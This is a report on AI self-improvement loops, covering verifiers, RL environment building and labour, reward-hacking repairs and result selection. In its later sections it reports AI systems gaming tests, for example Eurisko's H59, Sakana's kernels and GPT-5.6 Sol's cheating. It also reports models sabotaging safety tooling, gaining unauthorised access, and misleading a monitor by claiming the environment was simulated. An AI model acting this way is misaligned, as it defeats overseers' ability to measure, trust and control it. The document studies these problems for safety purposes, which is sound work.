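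After this training, the verifier no longer needs reference solutions. It criticises an attempt, another model revises it, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A model four times as large scored 17.8% on its own.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that writes the solutions, using the verifier's feedback, and tested how much depended on the reference solutions:

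| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with the model's own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The version without reference solutions achieved about 81% of the full gain on first attempts and 70% after 20 rounds. But all three versions began with RLVR, and further training still rewarded a model when its final answer matched the reference. The experiment therefore shows that a loop can work without human explanations of the errors, and mostly without worked solutions, but it still needs the right answers.

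### Generating verifiers with Veritas

*Veritas* addresses tasks that have no verifier. It has a coding agent write one from the task description and the starting environment, without seeing a solution. The agent also receives a description of the evidence the verifier will see, nine general principles, and, for some tasks, a library of 19,603 rules. Almost all the rules come from a collection of expert rubrics in finance and law.

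The researchers improved this scaffold through a loop of 32 rounds. In each round "a model or the researchers" proposed an edit, and software checked whether the new verifiers agreed better with the official verdicts of existing benchmarks. A model proposed 12 of the edits and the researchers proposed 20. Only four survived:

| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A model | Two new principles |
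| 12–25 | The researchers | Two changes, each for one benchmark |
| 26–32 | A model once, the researchers six times | None |

The model did better than the researchers by this count, since both of its successful edits became part of the final system. The researchers' two edits affected only benchmarks missing from the main results. However, the researchers changed the rule for accepting edits between phases, and the model's edits passed under the loosest version, which required neither a significance test nor a second run. After the loop ended, the researchers added the evidence description and the rule library themselves.

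Removing components shows that both kinds of work mattered. On simulated customer-service tasks, agreement with the official verdicts was 0.787 with every component in place, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.250 without the nine principles, two of which came from the loop, and to 0.472 without the rule library. The same coding agent with none of these additions scored 0.563. The version without principles did worse than that because the extra information led it to add checks that rejected correct work.

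The official verdicts also depended on people. The researchers tested the verifiers with solutions they knew were right or wrong, and settled every unexpected result by hand. On 23 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official verifier gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, hand-written checks gave full marks to incomplete solutions on 36 of 106 tasks.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found tests that were too strict, whereas *Veritas* found official verifiers that were too lenient. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI looked at problems that a model kept failing, which is where overly strict tests would show up. *Veritas* made small changes that broke correct solutions, which is a good way to find lenient verifiers.

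The generated verifiers had the opposite fault. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An improvement loop that used them would reject a lot of good work. Nobody has yet measured the effect, because the researchers left testing such a loop for future work.

### Verifiers that change with the system

A fixed verifier can become less useful as the system it scores improves. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets both change, for tasks such as open-ended writing that have no reference answers. The verifier is a program that scores a response on several criteria and combines the scores. It finds the weakest point in a draft, an agent makes one repair, and the verifier chooses between the two versions.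 The method also turns successful repairs into general advice for later tasks.

A language model occasionally proposes new versions of the verifier. To compare them without human grades, software prompts a model to damage one aspect of a response, for example by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good verifier should rate the original above the damaged version. The method selects the candidate with the highest accuracy on its weakest type of damage, so a verifier that is right 70% of the time on every type beats one that is right 95% of the time on most types and 55% on another.

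Evaluators preferred the resulting responses from an 8-billion-parameter model to its direct answers 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to repairing the current response, with smaller contributions from choosing and updating the verifier.

Their method needs no reference answers and no human grading during the run, so it relies less on people than self-trained verification or *Veritas* does. The researchers still chose three general types of damage: missing content, unsupported claims and irrelevant material. A model could add other types before the run if they recurred in its examples and fitted the researchers' rules. The list then stayed fixed, so a new verifier could win only by getting better at detecting the types of damage on it.

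## Who builds the environments in which agents practise?

An agent learning to repair software or fill in spreadsheets needs an environment to practise in, with files it can change and tools it can use, whereas a model can be trained on arithmetic with just a list of questions and a verifier. In 2025 and 2026, people made much of what went into these environments. These people included software engineers, professionals working as contractors, and open-source programmers who probably didn't know they were contributing. Language models now do a growing share of this work, often by reworking material that people produced.

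### From a software bug to a training task

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong date after 29 February. A user reports the fault, and a programmer fixes it and adds three tests that would catch it if it returned. To turn this into a training task, a developer takes the code as it stood just before the fix and installs it in a container, a sealed package with its own files and software, as the starting state. The agent's tools let it read and edit files and run commands. The user's report becomes the task text, and the programmer's tests become the hidden check. An attempt succeeds if those tests pass and no other test has stopped passing.

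Each attempt begins from a fresh copy of the container, so changes from one attempt don't carry over to the next. The developer also limits the agent's time or number of actions, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise continue indefinitely. The developer must keep the project's later history out of the container, since it includes the fix. In a post for *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report that models have cheated by looking at that history. They drew on interviews with 18 unnamed people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups.

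The user and the programmer, for their own reasons, supplied the parts that required knowledge of the calendar program. Software can now do most of the rest. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the developers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. Filters kept changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions. Software ran the tests with and without the human fix to confirm that the fix made failing tests pass and broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 proposed changes.

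*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar process, in which DeepSeek collected millions of reported problems and their fixes from GitHub, and an agent used them to build tens of thousands of working environments.

Developers control difficulty mainly by choosing which tasks to keep. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. Tasks this hard require many attempts, since at a 2% success rate even 64 attempts have only about a 73% chance of including a success. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and one way to check is to ask a person to solve it without seeing the answer. Developers may discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%, so a container and its tools can last much longer than the tasks inside it.

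This selection can also hide a lot of human work. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the coding agent ROME, reports about 60,000 candidate tasks. Experts designed some of them, and human annotators checked the rest, which were machine-made. The developers ran several models on the candidates and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. The final number therefore leaves out most of the tasks that people wrote or checked.

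### Copies of office software

Office work has no public archive comparable to GitHub, so developers have to build more of the environment themselves. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent gets raw data and a functioning copy of Excel, and must summarise revenue by region. A check then compares the agent's table with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one.

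A copy of a website used for training has to respond sensibly to whatever the agent tries. Builders of a simulated banking website must account for almost every step a user might take, according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Some suppliers hire overseas developers to imitate the screens of sites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers have a model write the copy, and that the result is faulty and useless for training.

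Software engineers build the environment, but professionals usually design the work agents do in it. Kourabi and Patel describe doctors, lawyers and finance specialists who write tasks and expected solutions, decide what should earn a reward, and sometimes grade a model's attempts. When no exact answer exists, they may write a rubric for a model judge to apply.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of these contractors, a former journalist who uses the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor, which supplies training data. They wrote requests a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and then other workers reviewed it. The managers called the customer only "the client", so Katya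 didn't know whose model she was helping to train.

According to the article, AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work looks like because no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

Checking the professionals' work is difficult too. A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it had caught some contractors using AI when they were supposed to supply their own judgement, in a report that appears in Mint as *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Training data that developers count as human may therefore contain some AI output.

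### Suppliers and their customers

More than 35 companies had begun selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell environments, and they can quickly find large numbers of people to write tasks. Laboratories also employ their own builders, partly to avoid suppliers' profit margins and partly to keep their training plans confidential.

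Anthropic and OpenAI appear to buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many start-ups and that a central team at OpenAI manages its suppliers. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources or the writers' judgement, so their agreement is only modest evidence of a difference.

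Mercor is one of the better-documented suppliers. It told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Its chief executive later claimed annualised revenue of $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors reportedly receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay, which at that revenue would be $3.3 million to $3.8 million a day. The same article puts daily payments at more than $4 million. These figures are roughly consistent, but they come from overlapping reports about one company.

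Better evidence comes from a customer, the chip company Nvidia, which has disclosed that it used Mercor's data in its two latest Nemotron models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. The article also relays a report that Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter. At $2 billion a year, Mercor would take in about $500 million a quarter, so Nvidia's payments could account for only a small part of that. Mercor also sells ratings and other data, so its revenue doesn't measure spending on environments.

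### Prices and spending

Few buyers publish what they pay, and most available figures come from anonymous sources. The broadest estimate, from *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge, covers every kind of training data.

| Item | Reported figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, without a named source |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One unnamed interviewee of Barber and Denain |
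| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several unnamed interviewees of Barber and Denain |
| One supplier contract | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Unnamed researchers in The Information |
| Anthropic's environments for one year | Over $1 billion | Reported internal discussions, which Barber and Denain cite |
| All training data, all buyers, in 2025 | Over $10 billion | Unnamed investors and insiders in *Feeding the machine* |

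Contractors' pay offers a rough check on the price of a task. Mint reports rates of up to $45 an hour for one video editor and $250 for a dermatologist. If a task takes four hours and the supplier pays the contractor 60% to 70% of what it charges, the customer would pay about $260 to $300 for the editor's work and $1,430 to $1,670 for the dermatologist's. Both estimates fall within the range the interviewees gave, although reviewing the tasks would add to the cost.

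At these prices, 200 tasks at $500 each would cost $100,000, which is more than a $20,000 copy of a website but less than a $300,000 copy of Slack. A laboratory can reuse either copy for later models, but it has to keep buying tasks as its models outgrow the old ones.

Computing still costs the laboratories much more than environments do. Epoch AI estimates, from figures in The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models in 2025. It reportedly discussed spending $1 billion, about a quarter as much, on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The two costs can be closer for a single task. Mechanize, an environment supplier, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing. Mechanize benefits from this comparison, because it makes paying even $2,000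 for a task look like a reasonable way to avoid wasting computing time.

Spending is a poor measure of how much people contribute. A laboratory may pay nothing for a bug report, a fix and a set of tests from an open-source project, even though a coding task depends on them.

### Why the builders are hard to see

Contracts keep much of this work secret. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Laboratories also pay about four to five times as much for exclusive environments as for ones the supplier may sell to others. Their purchases can reveal what they are training their models to do. When Meta absorbed much of the data supplier Scale AI, several other laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to concern that Meta would learn what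 data those laboratories wanted most.

Some developers disclose more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 1,827 environments for general tasks in addition to those for coding. A table in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 90,000 training tasks for coding agents and gives "Real" as the source of both the environments and the prompts. This indicates that people produced the original material, but not who they were or how much work they did. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) accompanies a release of training environments, so outsiders can examine the tasks.

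Descriptions of the results can make the builders even less visible. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". This is a fair description if nobody demonstrated the strategies, but people still chose the tasks and decided what counted as success, which influenced which strategies were worth developing.

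In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri described an older form of hidden labour, in which people did small paid tasks through online platforms, such as labelling pictures or checking content, for services that seemed to run automatically. They argued that automation keeps creating such work because companies use people to fill the gaps in what software can do. Dzieza (2023) described a similar workforce behind AI systems in a feature about annotators, including a graduate in Nairobi.

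Someone who labels a picture supplies one example, while an expert who designs an environment can write a rubric that is applied thousands of times. Suppose a lawyer spends several hours writing a rubric with 20 criteria, and an agent makes 64 attempts at the task in each of ten rounds of training. The lawyer's criteria then determine 12,800 separate judgements, and a mistake in one criterion affects 640 of them. Experts also tend to earn more, and they finish before the agent reaches its users, so the agent keeps working after they leave. By contrast, some of the workers in *Ghost Work* acted while a service was running, and the service would have stopped or slowed without them.

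The working conditions can be just as insecure. Katya's project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. Another contractor writes in Longreads (2026) of being hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, with no explanation. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible. Kourabi and Patel say that contracts typically last at least three months, which may be true for many contractors but wasn't for these two.

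### Environments built by models

Developers have begun to automate much of this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result. Its process for producing tasks includes these steps:

1. An agent installs the necessary software in a container, prepares the starting files, and writes the task text and tests.
2. The agent tests its own work, removes anything that would reveal the solution, and saves the container for reuse.
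3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent examines the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the task text, and ways to earn the reward without doing the work.

The third step provides evidence that the inspector could not get from reading the task alone. For example, if an agent passes the tests by an unintended route, the inspector can see how. An inspection agent can still miss faults, and it may miss the same ones as the agents that built and attempted the task.

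DeepSeek's employees also contribute by reporting cases in which a model failed during real work. Models then build environments that reconstruct the tools, the conversation and the conditions that led to the failure, but people's experience of using the system determines which weaknesses these environments target.

Alibaba uses a different method for its Qwen models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting new bugs into existing programs, so that one project can supply many tasks. A model writes a report for each bug, and the developers withhold the test files that reveal it. SWE-smith, a system described by Kourabi and Patel, inserts bugs in several ways. A model may add a subtle error or undo an earlier fix, or a simple program may swap the two branches of a conditional statement. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail, so it can't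 use faults that the project's tests would miss.

*Agent World Model* (2026) takes the automation further by generating entire environments for everyday activities, 1,000 in all. Each is code connected to a database, with tools the agent uses to read or change records. If the task is to cancel an order, software can check the order's record directly instead of asking a model whether the agent succeeded.

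### What people still supply

Machine-made environments often begin with material made by people. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem. All three work from code on GitHub. Another system, AgentScaler, builds its environments from 30,000 existing software interfaces.

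Specialised subjects may need experts at the start. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, developers began with realistic semiconductor work scenarios that experts had reviewed. Software turned these into environments and multi-step tasks. The developers then used the same process to generate tasks for game development and report that the resulting data was effective there too, but this doesn't establish how much expert review each new subject requires.

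People can also check the finished tasks, as they did for ROME. *MintAct* (2026) relies more on models. A coding agent generates environments and tasks for an agent that operates software through its screen, and revises them until the tasks are solvable. A language model judges whether the trained agent has succeeded, and that judgement sets the reward. The developers measure progress partly in environments generated by the same process, so tests from other sources are more informative.

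*Agent World Model* provides such evidence. Agents trained only in its generated environments performed well on three benchmarks whose environments the generator had not produced. This result doesn't show whether 1,000 environments built by people would have worked better. A fair comparison would require training the same base model separately on each kind, with equal amounts of computing, and testing it in environments from neither source. The cost of each kind also matters, because a laboratory might prefer 10,000 adequate environments to 1,000 excellent ones.

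Evidence from larger training efforts is harder to interpret. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash trained its coding agent in about 120,000 environments and also improved on other kinds of agent task, mathematics and general reasoning. But the wider set of training tasks mixed real and generated material, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. Chetan Rane, who manages environment products at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that some skills carry over but that there are "fundamental limitations". Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Xiaomi wants its model to appear broadly capable and Scale can sell more environments if each kind of work needs its own.

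Generated environments also leave out some kinds of work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that environments written in code can cover only subjects that a program can specify. Code can record whether an agent cancelled the right order, but it can't easily represent how a frustrated customer would react to the agent's explanation. A language model can play the customer, though *Agent World Model* describes model-simulated environments as less consistent than code. Someone must then decide what counts as a good explanation. Kourabi and Patel expect models to write more of the rubrics for such tasks, but in early 2026 people still wrote most of them.

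## Who repairs a loop when the model exploits it?

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined it they could not see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it closely, they found that its worth had risen because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever other heuristics produced a highly rated new conjecture.

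Johnson reports that Lenat first noticed the heuristic H59 because its worth kept rising during a run. A very useful heuristic would have produced the same pattern, so someone had to look at what H59 did.

Lenat's team could not rely on a check that a heuristic had contributed to a conjecture before receiving credit, because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have changed the check too. The team therefore added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify, so only people could revise it from then on. Later agents that rewrite their own code raise the same problem. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, faked the results of its tools.

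Another of Eurisko's faults needed no human repair. A new heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the program had created, and that heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted. H59 was different because its fault raised its own score. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will usually keep such an exploit until someone intervenes.

### From a suspicious score to a changed test

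Developers who train language models repair reward hacks in much the same way. They often first notice a score that rises too fast. They then read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to find out how it earned the score, and change the test, the penalty or the environment. After that, they may continue training or restart it from a version saved before the model learned the exploit.

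In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes finding one Monday that its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro had jumped by 20% over the weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Poolside's engineers suspected a reward hack because the model had not improved as much on other benchmarks, and they soon found and fixed the main cause. An exploit that raised the score slowly, or on every benchmark at once, would have been harder to notice.

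Users of AlphaEvolve have to make similar repairs. The system may ignore a constraint if breaking it costs too little, according to Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for those users. The guide considers a score of this form:

objective = score − w × penalty

Suppose one design scores 100 and obeys the constraint, while another scores 130 but breaks it, with a penalty of 20. The second design wins 110 to 100 if w is 1, but loses 90 to 100 if w is 2. To choose w, the user has to decide how much extra performance would justify breaking the constraint. If no amount would, the guide suggests adding an instruction that solutions that break it are invalid whatever their score. It also recommends testing the winning programs on data the search did not use.

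Every repair requires a decision of this kind, because the existing score can't show whether the behaviour it rewarded was what the designers wanted. One exploit Poolside describes is searching the web for reference solutions. A programmer who did this at work might be saving time, and a customer might want an agent to do the same. It is cheating in training only because the developers want the model to learn to solve the problems itself. When they block the search, they add a requirement that the original tests left out. They also have to decide how much to block, since blocking the whole web would prevent the model from learning to consult documentation.

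### Sakana's CUDA kernels

Sometimes the person who finds the fault has no connection with the developers. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) describes how the system used language models to convert code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels and then optimised them. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the original code.

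A kernel evaluation has to check output as well as speed, because a kernel that skips the calculation can finish almost instantly. If such a kernel also bypasses the output check, its apparent speed-up is almost unlimited.

Outside analysts could not confirm Sakana's figures. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits a Twitter user with finding the reason by examining some of the kernels. The system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged the exploit in a statement and admitted that the system might still be cheating.

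Sakana's own testing had not caught the fault before the announcement, so the correction depended on outsiders being able to examine the kernels. Without their scrutiny, the loop would have appeared far more capable than it was. Clark still considered some of the results impressive.

### What a model learns by cheating

Repairing a test doesn't necessarily undo what a model has already learned from exploiting it. Anthropic investigated this in a November 2025 study by 21 researchers from the company, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers first gave a pretrained model hints about how to earn rewards dishonestly, then trained it further on real programming tasks. The model learned to pass tests without solving the problems.

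The model also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not taught it. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists sabotage of safety research, interference with monitoring and false answers to questions about its goals. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

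The researchers tried several countermeasures. After further training with human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. The researchers told the model in its training prompts that it was allowed to exploit the tests, and this greatly reduced the other misbehaviour. Prompts that strictly warned against cheating increased that misbehaviour. Their explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to connect cheating with deception and sabotage.

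Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty test in place, so the model still earns rewards for problems it hasn't solved. Anthropic says it uses the method to train Claude, as a backstop for exploits the company fails to detect. The study provides little evidence of how often models discover exploits unaided, because the researchers supplied the hints.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simpler, publicly available environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting and harder-to-exploit environments both reduced it. The researchers also tried to protect a model by first training it on artificial documents meant to implant a belief. The model's behaviour suggested that it had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. Developers therefore need to test whether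 a repair prevents the harm, not just whether the model appears to have learned what it was taught.

### Environments that Anthropic repaired or paused

A company with many training environments may have to repair a large number at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several rounds of this work. In February 2026, the company noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. It did this even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because prompts in some other environments mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the environments.

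By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged possible faults, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

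During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. The faults included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and incorrect settings. The company doesn't say how many environments it had or how common each fault was, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the work involved.

Later that summer, Anthropic paused some training for a different reason, because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. After disclosing this in July, it suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, during which it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from an environment. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused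 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

This pause was a response to what the models had done, not to a misleading training score. Anthropic suspects that the two problems are related, because environments that reward cheating may make a model more willing to cause harm to complete a task. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its environment and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

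The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about the summer's incidents, because Anthropic selected 80 faulty environments, while ordinary training mixes faulty ones with many that work. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that its spring repairs prevented worse incidents, although it acknowledges that the repairs were imperfect.

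### How one judgement changed a measurement

People also have to decide how to treat cheating when they measure what a finished model can do. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods.

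| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates all use the same attempts by the model, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks for one person.

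To see how the counting rule can have such a large effect, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if those attempts are dropped, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the third method puts the task above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

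None of the methods is fully satisfactory. Some attempts that METR counts as failures might have succeeded legitimately if the model had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Dropping them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Data on long tasks was already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

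METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the people who write them may influence the result before anyone decides how to count an attempt.

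### Who checks the detector?

People can't read every transcript from a large training run, so developers increasingly use language models to look for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared human review with three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks that were easy to exploit: additional hidden tests, software that detected changes to the test files, and a language model as a judge. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder because people first have to agree on what counts as cheating.

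A judge usually receives a definition that somebody wrote. The prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as manipulating the evaluation instead of completing the task. It instructs the judge to give a score from 0 to 10 based on what a response does, not what it claims to do.

Studies define exploitation differently. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts any use of a known exploit, even if it doesn't raise the score, because the purpose of a monitor is to flag the attempt. METR counts only behaviour that improves the result.

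Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set its monitors to flag 2% of the attempts in which a model had passed honestly. One set of tasks had only 187 such attempts, so the threshold depended on about four of them. In a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million attempts, a 2% rate could leave people with as many as 106,000 false alarms to deal with.

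Monitors can also raise false alarms by mistaking honest failures for cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* allowed a monitor to wrongly flag at most 20% of honest failures, and found that a more capable model was better at telling the two apart. These false alarms can lead developers to repair an environment that works.

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had also made the opposite mistake, sometimes dismissing correct warnings as false alarms. This left faulty environments in training for longer. The company has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

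A model can also mislead the monitor checking it. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, but they caught the others they were tested on. In the missed incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behaviour.

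The search for incidents also had a gap. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which Claude had internet access. The company found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Since Claude was reviewing other Claude models' work, it may have shared some of their blind spots. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

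Another problem is that a model that loses reward during training whenever a detector flags it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging this. METR makes a similar argument for OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

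METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade the monitors. METR says the usual pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

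## How much do researchers add by choosing which results to report?

Developers usually run a loop many times and publish only some of what it produces. Unlike most human inputs, this choice can raise a reported score without changing the system. Choosing among results can also contribute to the loop itself, as when Lenat deleted heuristics from Eurisko in the morning and changed what it did the following night.

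People choose among four kinds of thing, and each choice can improve the system, the report or both.

| What people choose among | Improves the system if | Improves only the report if |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and random seeds | The winning run is really better and goes into use | It won by luck |
| Checkpoints, the versions saved during one run | Fresh tests confirm the chosen version | The test that picked the version also supplies its score |
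| Outputs | The system can pick out its own good outputs | People pick the good ones afterwards |
| Problems or projects | The results decide what the system works on next | The failures drop out of the account |

AlphaGo Zero chose among its own checkpoints through 400-game matches, in which a new checkpoint had to win more than 55% of the games to replace the current one. If the two were equally strong, the new one would win about 200 games, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass the threshold by luck only about 2% of the time. The winner then played the games from which the next version learned, so the selection was part of the loop.

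R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model did best on mathematics after its third round. Keeping that version may well give users the better model. But if researchers used the same tests to choose the round and to score it, the reported peak is probably a little too high.

### The best of ten equal runs

Suppose a developer trains a model ten times with different random seeds. The ten runs are equally good, and their scores vary normally around 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected score of the best run is:

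expected best = average + standard deviation × c

The number c is the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

c = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the n runs can be the best one, at x, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. For ten runs, c is about 1.54, so the expected best score is 50 + 2 × 1.54, or about 53.1.

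| Number of equal runs | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The lead grows slowly with the number of runs, so a developer can benefit without a huge search. If the old method is run once and the new one is reported as the best of ten runs, the new method will appear about 3 points better even if it changes nothing.

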